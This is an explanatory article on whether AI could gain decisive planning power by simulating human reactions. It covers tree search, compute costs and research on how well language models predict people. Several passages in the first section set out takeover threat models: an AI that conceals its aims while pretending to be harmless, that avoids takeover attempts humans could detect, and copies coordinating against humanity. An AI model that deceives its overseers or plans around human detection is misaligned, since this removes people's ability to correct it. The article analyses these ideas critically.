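# Simulation dominance: can an AI out-plan people by simulating their responses?

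## The claim and the assumptions behind it

Simulation dominance is a decisive planning advantage that an artificial intelligence (AI) system would gain by testing far more strategies against predicted human reactions than people can. People already do this on a small scale when generals war-game a campaign or companies ask their lawyers how a regulator might respond to a merger. According to the claim, a computer could run such exercises thousands or millions of times for a single decision, keep the plan with the best result, and so stay ahead of whatever people did in response. "Simulation dominance" is a convenient label, not an established term.

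### An AI chief executive and a merger

The clearest example comes from *What fully automated firms will look like* (2025), an essay that the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel developed with Ege Erdil and Tamay Besiroglu. Patel imagines a version of Google in which AI systems do all the work and all the managing, led by a central AI called "mega-Sundar" after Google's chief executive, Sundar Pichai. Mega-Sundar considers buying eBay to challenge Amazon, and wonders how the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), one of the two US agencies that review mergers, would respond. It simulates the next three years of the market and arrives at a likely outcome. With five minutes of data-centre time left, it evaluates 1,000 alternative strategies.

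Patel suggests that Google could reasonably spend $100 billion a year on computing for this one executive, since a single strategic insight might be worth billions. At that rate, five minutes would cost about $950,000, and each of the 1,000 alternatives would get roughly $950 of computing, or three tenths of a second of the whole system's time. Whether that is enough depends on how much detail a three-year forecast of a market and its regulator needs, and Patel doesn't explain how the simulated FTC would work. Mega-Sundar would learn from copies of itself throughout the company, and through them from every customer conversation and engineering decision. It would learn much more about Google this way than about what commissioners and their staff say to each other in Washington.

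Patel was only "25% sure" that the essay roughly describes how such firms would work. Following the writer Gwern Branwen, he also argues that planning inside a firm needs a slower outer check, which in a market economy comes from profits and losses. Without that check, a very large firm's internal optimisation could drift away from market realities. So even if Mega-Sundar simulates the FTC's response many times, the firm still has to find out how the FTC actually responds.

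### Bostrom's "strategizing" superpower

The idea is older than Patel's essay. In *Superintelligence* (2014), the philosopher Nick Bostrom listed six "cognitive superpowers" that would help a machine far more intelligent than people take control of the world. One is strategizing. *Superintelligence 8*, a summary of the relevant chapter for an online reading group, describes this as the ability to achieve distant goals and overcome opposition. The other five are improving its own intelligence, manipulating people, hacking, inventing technology and making money. Strategizing matters most in the covert preparation stage of Bostrom's takeover scenario, when the AI works out a robust long-term plan while pretending to be harmless.

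Bostrom counts an ability as "super" only if it substantially exceeds the combined capabilities of the rest of global civilisation. An AI that could out-plan eBay's board, or even the FTC, would fall well short of that. Bostrom's category also concerns what the AI can achieve, whereas Patel's example describes a mechanism, mass rehearsal against simulated people. Running a billion simulations might not make an AI a good strategist, and an AI might become a superb one by some other method.

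*Superintelligence 8* quotes a review by the computer scientist Ernest Davis, who doubted that greater intelligence would bring corresponding power. Bostrom had compared the gap between a superintelligence and a person to the gap between a person and a mouse. Davis asked what would follow if it were more like the gap between an elephant and a mouse, since elephants have far larger brains than mice but no corresponding control over them. His point applies to planning too, because a planner can foresee more than its opponents and still have no move that uses that foresight.

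### How the loop works

A planner of this kind proposes a plan, simulates the reactions to it and scores the result. It repeats this for many other plans, selects the one with the best average score, acts on it and observes what happens. An internal simulation, or rollout, is one imagined run from the first action through the predicted reactions to a scored outcome. Search is the process of generating, simulating and comparing plans before acting.

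To illustrate the procedure with invented figures, suppose mega-Sundar compares a plain bid for eBay with a bid that includes a promise to sell part of the business, and runs 200 rollouts of each. The simulated FTC sues in 120 of the plain-bid rollouts and 50 of the rollouts with the concession. A lawsuit ends the deal and costs $2 billion. A completed purchase is worth $10 billion without the concession and $8 billion with it. The plain bid averages $2.8 billion and the bid with the concession averages $5.5 billion, so mega-Sundar offers the concession.

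The comparison depends on the two counts of lawsuits, which come from the planner's world model, meaning whatever it uses to predict what follows from an action. The part that predicts what people or institutions will do is the human model. It could be a table of past FTC decisions or a language model playing the part of a commissioner. Model error is the difference between what the world model predicts and what would happen. If the real FTC would sue over three quarters of the bids with a concession, rather than the predicted one quarter, that plan is worth $0.5 billion on average and the planner has picked the worse option. More rollouts would not reveal the mistake, because they would only estimate the wrong number more precisely.

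Joseph Carlsmith (2021) calls the same pattern "agentic planning" in *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?*, a long analysis of the case for worrying about AI takeover. A system plans in this sense if it uses a model of how actions cause outcomes to choose actions whose outcomes rate highly by its objectives. MuZero, which learns a model of a game such as chess or Go and uses it to plan its moves, qualifies. A thermostat does not, and neither does a language model that writes an excellent business plan on request, unless it uses the plan to choose its own actions.

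A prediction or plan also has a horizon, which is how far ahead it reaches in time or steps. Mega-Sundar's horizon is three years. With an open-loop plan, the planner settles every action in advance, so the plan works only if the predicted reactions occur. An open-loop bid for eBay would fix the price, the concessions and the lobbying campaign on the first day. With a closed-loop plan, the planner revises after each observation. A closed-loop bid would start with an offer, and if the FTC unexpectedly asked for documents about advertising, the planner would run its search again from there.

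### A strong and a moderate version

People can mean very different things by simulation dominance. In the strong version, an AI scripts a long chain of events by predicting exactly how each person will react. AI Impacts' *AI Safety Arguments Affected by Chaos* (2023), by Jeffrey Heninger and Aysja Johnson, retells such a story. In it, people keep an AI confined and only talk to it. The AI makes a remark that leads its listener to use a slightly different tone of voice with the next person they meet. This sets off a sequence of events too intricate for any human to follow, which ends with nanofactories that can kill everyone.

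This is an open-loop plan with a very long horizon, so it needs a very accurate model of people. If a script needs 20 reactions in a row, and the planner has a 90 percent chance of predicting each one correctly, independently of the others, the whole script succeeds about 12 percent of the time. At 99 percent accuracy, it succeeds about 82 percent of the time, but a script of 100 reactions succeeds only about 37 percent of the time. A planner could improve the odds by choosing steps that tolerate several different reactions, but the more it did this, the less the plan would resemble the story.

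It is unclear how many people believe the strong version. Heninger and Johnson found no written example of the tone-of-voice story and relied on what they call oral tradition. They add that the story is not a crux for many people. Their companion post, *Superintelligence Is Not Omniscience* (2023), drew replies that rejected exact prediction as the standard. One commenter argued that a capable AI asked to solve a problem would produce plans that "do not rely on predicting unpredictable things". Others pointed out that steering an unpredictable system takes repeated intervention and stops working once contact with the system ends.

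Those replies describe the moderate version, in which the AI makes better choices on average and revises them as events unfold. It only needs to choose somewhat better than its opponents this week, see what happens, and do so again. It does not need to know what the FTC will do in March of next year. A small edge can add up. If one side has a 55 percent chance of winning each of 101 separate exchanges, it wins the majority about 84 percent of the time. This assumes that the exchanges count equally and that the edge persists, but people who keep losing in the same way tend to change what they do.

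The moderate version is easier to believe, but a planner that does only slightly better on average may not have the *decisive* advantage that defines simulation dominance. How large its lead could become depends partly on headroom, the gap between the best human performance at a task and the best possible performance. AI Impacts use tic-tac-toe and chess to show the range. Almost everyone learns as a child how to force a draw at tic-tac-toe, so no intelligence could do better. In chess, machines have been ahead of the best human since 1997. Nobody knows the size of the gap for bargaining with regulators or running a country, and the computer scientists Boaz Barak and Ben Edelman have argued that extra intelligence helps less as goals become longer-term.

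### Five assumptions

Both versions depend on the same five conditions, although the strong version needs them to hold almost perfectly.

1. The planner has enough computing power. Ten options at each of six steps already make a million possible plans, and each plan needs many rollouts if the reactions to it are uncertain.

2. The human model is accurate. For the moderate version it has to rank plans in roughly the right order, which is a weaker demand than predicting what a particular person will say.

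3. The planner has enough information about the actual situation. A perfect understanding of how regulators think does not reveal that a rival met them yesterday. The newsletter article *Why I'm skeptical simulation can enable superintelligence*, in Understanding AI, makes a related objection: accurate simulation requires a lot of real-world data, and computing power does not supply it.

4. Reactions stay predictable for long enough. Forecasts have to reach the consequences that separate a good plan from a bad one, or else the planner must be able to observe and correct its course before they fail. The objection from chaos, meaning dynamics in which small differences in the starting state grow exponentially, is an objection to this assumption.

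5. Opponents cannot match or evade the prediction. They might match it by running AI planners of their own. They might evade it by keeping secrets or by playing a mixed strategy, which means choosing at random among actions with set probabilities so that no predictor can know the choice.

AI systems' clearest advantage over people is computing power, and Patel's example relies mostly on it, since no boardroom could consider 1,000 alternatives in five minutes. But more computing power alone would not satisfy the other four conditions. The assumption about opponents is questionable even within Patel's scenario. If Google can run a mega-Sundar, Amazon can presumably run an equivalent, and the FTC might rent one. Google's planner would then be predicting other planners, and its advantage over unaided humans would be a poor guide to who wins.

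### Which takeover arguments need the claim

Simulation dominance matters to arguments about AI takeover because it affects whether people could respond in time. Much of the hope for catching a dangerous AI depends on it making mistakes that people notice, or on people improvising a defence it did not expect. Both would be less likely if the AI had already simulated people's responses. In a recap of Bostrom's superpowers in the Cold Takes essay *AI Could Defeat All Of Us Combined*, Holden Karnofsky describes an AI that makes better plans than humans could imagine and avoids any takeover attempt that humans might detect and stop.

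The AI could also be planning on behalf of people. Forethought's *AI-Enabled Coups*, a report on how a small group could use AI to seize power, warns that exclusive access to advanced AI could give plotters unprecedented resources for political strategy, propaganda and finding legal weaknesses in constitutional safeguards. A moderate advantage might be enough for them, since they would already have human allies and perhaps public office.

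Karnofsky's own argument does not require superhuman planning. It starts from an estimate that training the first AI of roughly human ability would take far more computing power than running it. Whoever trained the system could therefore use the same computers to run several hundred million copies for about a year each. That is over 1,000 times the workforce of Intel or Google, and roughly 5 to 10 percent of the world's working-age population. The copies could earn money, rent more hardware and research how to run still more copies. Karnofsky argues that if so many workers with human-like skills coordinated against humanity, civilisation would be in serious trouble even if none of them could out-think a capable person.

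More recent estimates of the number of copies are lower, though still very high. In an October 2026 report that appears under Epoch AI's *Economic impact of AI*, Jason Li estimates that the AI chips shipped through 2027 could have enough memory to run 33 to 171 million copies of a frontier model at once, or billions of copies of efficient open models. Li's figure covers the whole industry's chips, while Karnofsky's was for the computers behind one training run. In an essay quoted in Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026), Dario Amodei, the head of the AI company Anthropic, imagines a "country of geniuses" with 50 million inhabitants, all much more capable than any Nobel Prize winner or statesman.

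The argument from numbers also makes a demanding assumption, that the copies work together against people. Karnofsky grants this for the sake of argument and leaves the reasons for later. The argument partly overlaps with simulation dominance, because a hundred million competent analysts could test many more plans than any government's staff. But it does not require any single copy to predict people better than people predict each other.

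Such arguments still require a modelling ability that Carlsmith calls "strategic awareness". A system has it if it plans using models that represent, with reasonable accuracy, what would follow from gaining and keeping power over people and the real-world environment. As a rough test, Carlsmith asks whether the system could predict, about as well as humans can, what would happen if it had more computing power or tried to stop humans from turning it off. AlphaGo, the program that beat the best human Go players, lacks strategic awareness because it models only the Go board.

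This is a far lower bar than simulating the FTC 1,000 times. Carlsmith's argument also requires the system to outperform the best humans at some tasks that bring power. The examples include political and military strategy, but also hacking, engineering and scientific research. A system could meet this requirement through hacking alone, even if its predictions of people were only ordinary.

Planning skill is only one ingredient of power. In *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?*, Sienicki and Sienicki (2026) treat a system's effective power as a function of its cognitive capabilities, its autonomy, its resources, the authority that people delegate to it, its coordination with other systems, and the institutions and controls around it. They do not think that serious risk requires superintelligence, since a mediocre system in a critical position can do great damage. They add that this does not show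 that moderately capable systems could cause an existential catastrophe. Showing that would require a credible account of how the damage became permanent.

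## Planning by simulation and what it costs

The assumption about computing power is the easiest of the five to check, because AI companies publish their prices and game-playing programs have planned by simulation for about twenty years. Those programs also search more efficiently than mega-Sundar did in the eBay example, where it ran 200 rollouts of every bid, even those doing badly. A good search procedure soon drops bad plans and uses its computing power on the promising ones.

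### Monte Carlo tree search

The best-known procedure of this kind is Monte Carlo tree search. It builds a tree of possible futures, with the present position at the root. Each branch is an action that leads to a new position with branches of its own. *Mastering the Game of Go without Human Knowledge*, by Silver, Schrittwieser and colleagues, describes the version in AlphaGo Zero, a Go program that DeepMind published in 2017. A neural network guides the search. For any board position, the network gives each legal move a probability, which reflects how promising the move seems before any search. It also gives the position a value, which estimates who will win.

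*Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) divides each simulation into four phases:

1. Select. Starting at the root, the program follows the branch with the highest score, then the best branch from there, until it comes to a position it has not yet examined.
2. Expand. It adds this position to the tree, with a branch for every legal move.
3. Evaluate. The network estimates the value of the new position.
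4. Back up. The program carries that value back along the path to the root. Every branch on the path gets one more visit and a new average.

The selection rule decides where the effort goes. At a position s, the program chooses the action a that has the highest value of

Q(s, a) + c × P(s, a) × √(Σ N(s, b)) / (1 + N(s, a))

Q(s, a) is the average value of the simulations that have gone through action a so far. The rest of the formula is a bonus for exploring. P(s, a) is the probability the network initially assigned to the action, N(s, a) is the number of visits to it, and Σ N(s, b) is the total number of visits to all actions available at s. The constant c sets the size of the bonus. Since an action's own visits are in the denominator, its bonus shrinks each time the program tries it, and in the long run the average value determines the choice.

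Here is an invented position with three legal moves, after 100 simulations and with c set to 1:

| Move | Visits N | Average value Q | First-glance probability P | Bonus | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 80 | 0.60 | 0.5 | 0.06 | 0.66 |
| B | 19 | 0.50 | 0.3 | 0.15 | 0.65 |
| C | 1 | 0.40 | 0.2 | 1.00 | 1.40 |

The next simulation goes to C because the program has tried it only once, even though it looks like the worst move. If C keeps returning values near 0.40, its score falls below A's after six more visits, and the search goes back to A. When time runs out, the program plays the move with the most visits. After the opponent replies, it keeps the part of the tree that is still relevant and searches again from there, so this is closed-loop planning.

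Earlier Go programs evaluated a new position by playing a fast game from it to the end, originally called a "rollout". AlphaGo Zero instead relies on its network's estimate of the position, so the search tree only has to reach positions the network can evaluate. A merger planner could save as much computing if it had a reliable way to score a half-finished deal.

### What search added in AlphaGo Zero

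Silver and colleagues measured the search's contribution by entering the network in a tournament both with and without it. Without search, the network played the move to which it assigned the highest probability, and its Elo rating was 3,055. With search, at five seconds a move, the same network was rated 5,185. A lead of 200 points on the Elo scale means winning about 75 percent of games.

AlphaGo Lee, the version that beat the champion Lee Sedol in 2016, had an Elo rating of 3,739. By the Elo formula, the network alone would win about 2 percent of its games against AlphaGo Lee. Adding search raised its rating far above AlphaGo Lee's.

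If anything, the 2,130-point gap understates search's contribution, because the network's strength without search was itself largely a product of earlier searches. The network learned by imitating the moves that search selected and by predicting who would win games played with search, and each improved network made the next round of searches better. In training, each move took 1,600 simulations and about 0.4 seconds.

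AlphaGo Zero taught itself to win at Go rather than learning to predict people. Silver and colleagues trained a second network of the same design on games between human experts. That network was better at predicting professionals' moves, but AlphaGo Zero beat it within 24 hours of starting training. In Go, a program can search for the best move without predicting what a particular human would do next. Simulation dominance depends on such predictions, and AlphaGo Zero's results don't show how well a machine can make them.

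### Trading training for search

A planner can use computing power for training, before it faces a decision, or for search, when it makes one. *Scaling Scaling Laws with Board Games* (Jones, 2021) measured how far one can replace the other. Jones trained about 200 AlphaZero-style programs to play Hex, a game in which two players race to connect opposite sides of a board. The boards ranged from 3×3 to 9×9. Jones saved 2,800 snapshots of the programs during training and played them against each other, then varied the size of the search tree on the largest board from 1 position to 512.

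For each tenfold increase in training compute, a program needed only about a fifteenth of the search to play equally well, until the search tree had shrunk to a single position and there was no search left to remove. Jones had expected computing during play to be much "cheaper" than computing during training. He suggested that the exchange is nearly even because search only has to improve the current move, whereas training has to improve play in every position that might come up.

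Jones also found that a program with twice its opponent's computing power won about two thirds of their games. This matches a simple model in which each player draws one random number per unit of computing and the highest number wins. Jones suggests that Hex might work like this, with each player drawing on a pool of strategies as large as its computing budget, though on this evidence the match could be a coincidence.

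In this model, which is simulation dominance in its purest form, a player with 1,000 times its opponent's computing power would win 1,000 of every 1,001 games. But both players can see which of their own numbers is highest, whereas a company comparing 1,000 bids has only its world model's prediction for each. In Hex, more computing power also stops helping once play is perfect, and Jones's best programs were on a par with MoHex, which plays perfectly on these boards. Reaching perfect play took seven times as much computing power for each step up in board size.

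*AlphaZero Neural Scaling and Zipf's Law* (2024) cites similar scaling that Neumann and Gros found in Connect Four and Pentago. The evidence for reasoning models, which are language models that write out long intermediate work before they answer, is rougher but points the same way. gu-log's *AI Inference Costs Drop 5-10x Every Year* (2026) recounts an Epoch AI comparison of two models with the same score on FrontierMath, a hard mathematics test. The earlier model wrote 43 million tokens (pieces of text averaging about three quarters of an English word), and one from eight months later wrote 5 million. Epoch was replying to the philosopher Toby Ord, who had argued that harder problems need more thinking and that the cost of running AI would therefore remain a burden.

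The trend has continued. According to Newsroom America's *OpenAI Launches GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol, Claiming Frontier Performance at Lower Cost* (2026), GPT-6.2 Astra scored 5.2 points higher than its predecessor on a test of multistep professional work, at less than a third of the cost. OpenAI had cut its prices by 20 to 60 percent, too little to explain the whole saving, so the new model must also have processed less text. These comparisons don't give an exchange rate like Jones's, because developers change a model's data, methods and size all at once.

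Users can still pay for more thinking from a given model. In *GPT‑6.2 Astra and GPT‑6.2 Sol*, Willison (2026) asked Astra to draw a pelican riding a bicycle. The drawing cost 12 cents at the "high" effort setting and 89 cents at the maximum.

Jones's trade-off means that the number of rollouts is a poor measure of a planner's strength. A well-trained planner might recognise a good bid almost at once, just as AlphaGo Zero's network recognises a good move. But it would first need an enormous amount of practice at something very similar to the real task.

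### Why games suit the method

AlphaGo Zero got that practice because Go is unusually convenient for a planner. The programmers gave it the exact rules, so it could always compute which position a move would lead to. It could start a new game at any time, and the strongest version played 29 million games against itself in about 40 days. Each game ended in a win or a loss, which the program recorded as +1 or −1.

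A bid for eBay has none of these advantages. Nobody can write down the rules by which commissioners and judges decide, and Google can't make the same bid a thousand times to see what happens. The result may take years to arrive, and even then people may disagree about whether the purchase was a good idea.

MuZero shows that a planner can search ahead without being given the rules of the game. It uses a trained network to predict the consequences of each move. It still learned from games that it could restart at will and that ended in a clear score.

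Go is also convenient because one player's gain is the other's loss and both can see the whole board. The search can therefore assume that the opponent will look for the reply that is worst for the program, and any weaker reply only helps the program. This is why AlphaGo Zero didn't need a model of human players. The same assumption would mislead mega-Sundar, because the FTC isn't trying to minimise Google's profits and will accept some concessions that Google can easily afford. Mega-Sundar would overlook those deals if it treated the agency as a pure enemy, so it needs a model of what the agency wants.

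### How branching limits look-ahead

Even with exact rules, the number of possible plans grows very quickly with their length. If each step has ten options, every extra step multiplies the number of plans by ten. A planner that can run a million times as many simulations as its rival can therefore look only six steps further ahead if both try every combination (exhaustive search).

K times more computing allows a planner to simulate log K / log b extra steps, where b is the number of options at each step. With two options at each step, a million times more computing adds about 20 steps. In Go, where the first player can choose any of 361 points, it adds fewer than three moves. People's responses also multiply the outcomes. If each of the planner's ten options could meet with ten different responses, a single round has 100 outcomes, and a million times more computing adds only three rounds.

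But strong programs do not search exhaustively. A game of Go can open with about 130,000 different sequences of two moves. AlphaGo Zero's 1,600 simulations per move in training could not have covered even those, yet its searches still improved on the network's first choices because they skipped most moves and followed a few promising lines deeply. If good judgement narrows ten options at each step to the three worth considering, a million times more simulations lets the planner look more than 12 steps further ahead instead of six. However, the planner will miss a good plan if its initial judgement rates that plan too low to try.

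Gwern Branwen makes a broader version of this reply in *Complexity no Bar to AI*. He is responding to writers such as Ramez Naam, who argue from computational complexity theory that AI will run into steeply diminishing returns. They reason that the problems worth solving get much harder as they get bigger, so even a far more powerful machine could solve only slightly bigger ones. It would gain only slightly greater rewards, and the consequences would be small.

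Branwen rejects nearly every step. Many of the hardness results concern exact answers in the worst case, and few people need those. The standard example is the travelling salesman problem, finding the shortest route through a list of cities. Researchers have found a route through 1,904,711 places around the world that is at most 0.0474 percent longer than the best possible one. A planner can also change the problem. Warehouse owners put barcodes on the floor so that robots don't have to find their way as people do. Similarly, a company could put a deadline on an offer, leaving the other side fewer ways to respond.

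Branwen's other main point is that small advantages add up in competition. A 2016 chess engine rated 3,358 should score about 94 percent in single games against Magnus Carlsen at his peak rating of 2,882. Its chance of winning a five-game match is about 99.8 percent.

This is a good answer to anyone who thinks that complexity theory makes superhuman planning impossible, but it doesn't show that planning against people will work as well as chess or route-finding. Anyone can measure a route's length, and mathematicians can prove how close it is to the shortest possible, but there is no comparable measure for a merger strategy. The chess calculation also depends on repeated games, whereas a company may only get one chance to buy eBay. Branwen concedes that working out an AI's limits would take a much more detailed analysis, linking computing power to performance on many tasks, and that performance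 to economic, military or social outcomes.

### The price of a simulated committee

Suppose a planner wants to know how a 12-member committee would respond to a proposal, and has a language model play every member. If the committee talks for 20 rounds and each member writes 500 tokens (nearly 400 words) per round, the model writes 120,000 tokens over 240 turns.

The model reads far more than it writes, because before each turn it has to read everything the members have said so far. The second speaker reads 500 tokens, the third reads 1,000 and the last reads 119,500. Over the whole discussion, the model reads about 14.3 million tokens, roughly 120 times what the committee writes.

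The cost depends heavily on how the provider charges for this repeated reading. AI companies give a large discount for "cached" input, which is text the model has recently processed and whose results the provider has kept. OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Sol, an efficient model for everyday work, costs $2 per million tokens of new input, $0.10 for cached input and $10 for output. GPT-6.2 Astra, the stronger model, costs four times as much in each category. The small GPT-6 Luna costs $0.10, $0.01 and $0.50, according to OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-6.1 Sol*. The table applies these prices to 1,000 strategies with 100 runs each and treats all the reading as cached except in the last column.

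| Model | Writing, per run | Re-reading, per run | Total per run | 100,000 runs | 100,000 runs without caching |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Luna | $0.06 | $0.14 | $0.20 | $20,000 | $149,000 |
| GPT-6.2 Sol | $1.20 | $1.43 | $2.63 | $263,000 | $3.0 million |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | $4.80 | $5.74 | $10.54 | $1.05 million | $12.0 million |

A large company could easily afford $263,000 if a multibillion-dollar purchase depended on the answer. Mega-Sundar had about $950 to spend on each alternative strategy, which would pay for 360 runs on Sol.

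The actual cost would probably be higher. Current models reason privately before they answer, and providers charge for that reasoning as output. With 5,000 tokens of reasoning before each turn, the 100,000 runs on Sol would cost about $1.5 million. Rereading a 100,000-token case file at every turn would nearly double the cost in the table. Providers also charge for storing text in the cache, which would add about 30 cents to each run at the rate listed in TrustList's *GPT-6.2 Sol*.

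A planner could also save money by giving each strategy ten runs and then giving the best 50 another 90 runs each. It would then need 14,500 runs instead of 100,000, and the cost on Sol would fall from $263,000 to about $38,000. This applies the idea behind tree search to a flat list of plans. However, ten unlucky runs could eliminate a good strategy. Even after 100 runs, if the simulated committee approves a proposal about half the time, the estimated approval rate has a standard error of five percentage points, so the planner could easily confuse a 50 percent chance of approval with a 55 percent chance.

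The cost also grows tenfold with each added decision that has ten options. A thousand strategies covers every combination of only three such decisions. Simulating four would cost $2.6 million on Sol, and six would cost $263 million. In *What fully automated firms will look like*, Patel wonders whether a future board might spend $10 billion on Monte Carlo tree search over different one-year plans. At Sol's prices, that would buy 3.8 billion committee runs, enough for 100 runs of every combination of about seven decisions. An exhaustive search could therefore consider one ten-option decision about every seven weeks of the year. To plan in finer detail, the planner would have to know in advance which options to ignore.

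At 100 tokens a second, a plausible speed for a large model, the simulated committee's 120,000 tokens take 20 minutes. If a real committee takes three weeks to reach a decision, the simulation is about 1,500 times as fast. The 100,000 runs don't depend on each other, so with enough hardware they could all happen in the same 20 minutes. The world probably has enough hardware, since each committee needs only one active speaker at a time and Li's estimate for efficient models was billions of copies.

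Extra hardware can't shorten a single discussion so easily, because each member has to wait for the previous one to speak before answering. Mega-Sundar had five minutes left, and simulating this committee takes 20. It would have to use a model that writes 400 tokens a second, or shorten the discussion and lose some of the detail that made it worth simulating. Cheaper service can lengthen the delay. TrustList lists a 30 percent discount on Sol for customers who accept a two-hour window. If each of the 240 turns took the full two hours, the discussion would last 20 days, about as long as the real one.

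### Falling prices

These figures will soon be out of date. *AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology* (Roodman and Bye, Epoch AI, 2026) estimates that the cost of reaching a given benchmark score has fallen about 13-fold a year. The estimate is based on the cheapest way to reach various scores on five tests of mathematics, science and games of skill. In January 2025, scoring 75 percent on a test of PhD-level science cost about $0.30 a question. Less than 18 months later it cost $0.0004, a 725-fold drop.

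If prices fall 13-fold a year, the $263,000 committee exercise would cost about $20,000 after one year and $1,600 after two. The same decline would help exhaustive search much less. Each year, a planner facing ten options at each step could search only slightly more than one step further ahead for the same money.

The rate of decline varies. Roodman and Bye found that the price of a new level of performance falls about 75-fold a year at first, and about 4.7-fold a year two years later. Prices fell more slowly for games than for mathematics. *The Price of Progress* (2025) puts the overall decline at five- to tenfold a year, of which about threefold comes from better algorithms.

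Prices may also be a poor guide to the cost of useful work. One reader of Roodman and Bye's article pointed out that open-ended tasks need retries, checks and a person to approve the result, and expected the total cost to fall much more slowly. Another asked how much of the fall in prices came from investors covering AI companies' losses. Both points matter for a simulated committee, whose output can't be checked against a known correct answer.

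As prices fall, the FTC and eBay can also afford such exercises. A planner can keep running far more simulations than they do only if it has a far bigger budget or models they cannot use.

### Emulated brains and simulated crowds

Simulating the committee takes little computing power because the AI only imitates what members of such a committee tend to write. Whole brain emulation would instead copy the structure of a particular brain and reproduce its activity. Published estimates of the computing power this would take range from 10^11 to 10^43 operations per second, because nobody knows how much biological detail an emulation needs. In a 2008 roadmap, Anders Sandberg and Nick Bostrom estimated about 10^18 operations per second for a model of neurons firing, and 10^43 if the emulation had to follow individual molecules.

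OpenAI does not publish the size of its models, but one that uses 100 billion parameters for each token would need roughly 10^17 operations for the whole 20-round discussion. Emulating 12 people who each spend 100 hours on the same case would need about 4 × 10^17 operations at the lowest estimate, only a few times more. With a model of firing neurons, one run of one strategy would need 4 × 10^24 operations, or about 140 years on a chip that performs 10^15 operations a second. Emulating the people at the level of individual molecules would need about 4 × 10^49 operations, far beyond any foreseeable computer.

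Emulation would also require detailed scans of the real committee members' brains, which they are unlikely to give an opponent. A planner in the near future would therefore use language models or something similar. Whether these behave enough like the people they represent is a separate question from cost.

Researchers have run language-model simulations with far more than 12 participants. Ziyi Yang and colleagues (2024) built OASIS, which simulates social networks such as X and Reddit with up to a million agents. In *On the Limits of Agency in Agent-based Models* (2024), Ayush Chopra and colleagues simulated 8.4 million residents of New York City during the COVID-19 pandemic. To reduce computation, they asked a language model about types of people instead of each resident. Haoxiang Guan and colleagues (2025) used up to a billion agents in experiments on trust and the spread of opinions.

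The number of agents is a poor guide to how carefully each one is simulated. The 100,000 committee runs would involve 1.2 million simulated members, slightly more than OASIS, and each would speak 20 times after reading everything the others had said. Giving a billion agents one 500-token turn each on GPT-6 Luna would cost $250,000 for the writing alone, nearly as much as all 100,000 committee discussions on Sol.

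## How well AI models predict people's responses

A planner can simulate a committee 100,000 times, but this helps only if the simulated members respond as the real ones would. Researchers have mostly compared language models with ordinary people who answered surveys or took part in experiments, because thousands of them can be asked the same question. Regulators and chief executives are much harder to study this way, so the evidence about them is only indirect.

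### Averages, effects and individuals

The easiest thing to predict is usually a population's average answer, such as the share of Americans who think Google is too powerful. It is harder to predict the effect of an intervention, which is how much an action changes what people think or do. If 40 percent of eBay's sellers oppose a merger, and only 30 percent would oppose it after reading a letter from Google, the letter's effect is 10 percentage points. One person's choice, such as a commissioner's vote on the merger, is usually even harder to predict.

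A planner chooses between actions, so it most needs to predict how its choice will change people's responses. In the earlier example, the simulated FTC sued over 60 percent of plain bids and 25 percent of bids with a concession. Suppose the real FTC behaves the same way, but a second model predicts a 42.5 percent chance of a lawsuit for both bids. That model gets the average exactly right, but it values the plain bid at $4.9 billion and the bid with the concession at $3.75 billion, so it recommends the worse plan. A third model that overstated both risks by ten percentage points would still recommend the better plan, because the same error applies to both bids.

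Three measures come up repeatedly in this research:

- Correlation (r) shows whether predictions and real results rise and fall together, on a scale from −1 to 1. It ignores size. If three advertisements change support for a policy by 1, 2 and 3 points, and a model predicts 10, 20 and 30, the correlation is a perfect 1.
- Cohen's d measures the size of an effect. It divides the difference between two groups' average answers by the standard deviation, which is the typical spread of answers within a group. On a seven-point scale, a rise from 4.0 to 4.5 gives a d of 0.5 if the standard deviation is 1, but a d of 2 if it is only 0.25.
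- Normalised accuracy compares a model with people's own consistency. If people repeat their earlier answer 80 percent of the time, a model that is right 68 percent of the time has a normalised accuracy of 85 percent.

### Public opinion

Language models are good at predicting the results of ordinary opinion surveys. *Using AI to Simulate the Behaviour of European Populations* (2026) compared Claude Opus 5 and Opus 5.5 with a much smaller, purpose-built model that can run on a laptop. Only about 6 percent of respondents would have had to change their answers for the real results to match any one model's predictions. On a set of new questions, Opus 5.5 did best, with an error of 3.3 percent.

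However, much simpler forecasts are also accurate. In another part of the same test, the small model had an error of 4.5 percent, compared with 5.1 percent for a statistical model based on demographics and 5.6 percent for the national figure alone. People in the same country answer many questions in similar ways, so a sophisticated model has little left to explain.

Results are worse when the questions are less familiar. *Grounding Language Models in Revealed Audience Behavior* (Jung and An, 2026) reports that the best models score 40.8 out of 100 on SimBench, a 2025 benchmark that combines 20 datasets of human answers and choices. In *Digital Twins are Funhouse Mirrors*, Peng, Gui and colleagues (2025) compared people's answers with those of "digital twins", language models given detailed information about particular individuals, in 19 new studies on topics such as hiring algorithms, luxury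 goods and misinformation. On average, the twins' mean answer was 0.35 standard deviations away from the human mean. A researcher could expect to get about as close by asking eight to ten people.

Models also tend to predict responses that vary less than people's real ones. *BehaviorBench* (Huang, Xie et al., 2026) tested 20 models on 12 tasks, including economic games, personality questionnaires and problems from economics contests. Gemini 3.1 Pro and Claude Opus 5 did best overall. The general-purpose models were better at predicting the average response, but understated how much people differ. Models trained specifically on behavioural data reproduced this variety better, though they were often worse at predicting individuals. Training on a wider mix of data improved both.

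Simulated responses that vary too little can mislead a planner even when their average is right. For example, a company that raises its prices loses the customers who mind the most. If a model simulates customers who all mind about equally, it may predict that nobody leaves.

### GPT-4 and 70 experiments

The best-known evidence that language models can predict experimental effects is *Predicting Results of Social Science Experiments Using Large Language Models*, a 2024 working paper by Hewitt, Ashokkumar and colleagues. They collected 70 survey experiments on representative samples of Americans, with 105,165 participants and 476 effects. In a typical experiment, some participants read a message and others don't, then all answer the same questions. Hewitt and colleagues asked GPT-4 to answer as various Americans would under each condition, and took the difference in its answers between conditions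 as the predicted effect.

The predictions had a correlation of 0.85 with the real effects, which was as good as or better than human forecasters' predictions. GPT-4 could not simply have remembered the results, because the correlation was similarly high for unpublished studies that were not in its training data (*LLM Social Simulations Are a Promising Research Method*, 2025). In another early test, *Can large language models help predict results* (Lippert, Dreber and colleagues, 2024) compared GPT-4 with 119 experts on a large study of emotions and gender. GPT-4's forecasts had a correlation of 0.89 with the results, compared with 0.87 for the experts' and only 0.07 for the older GPT-3.5's.

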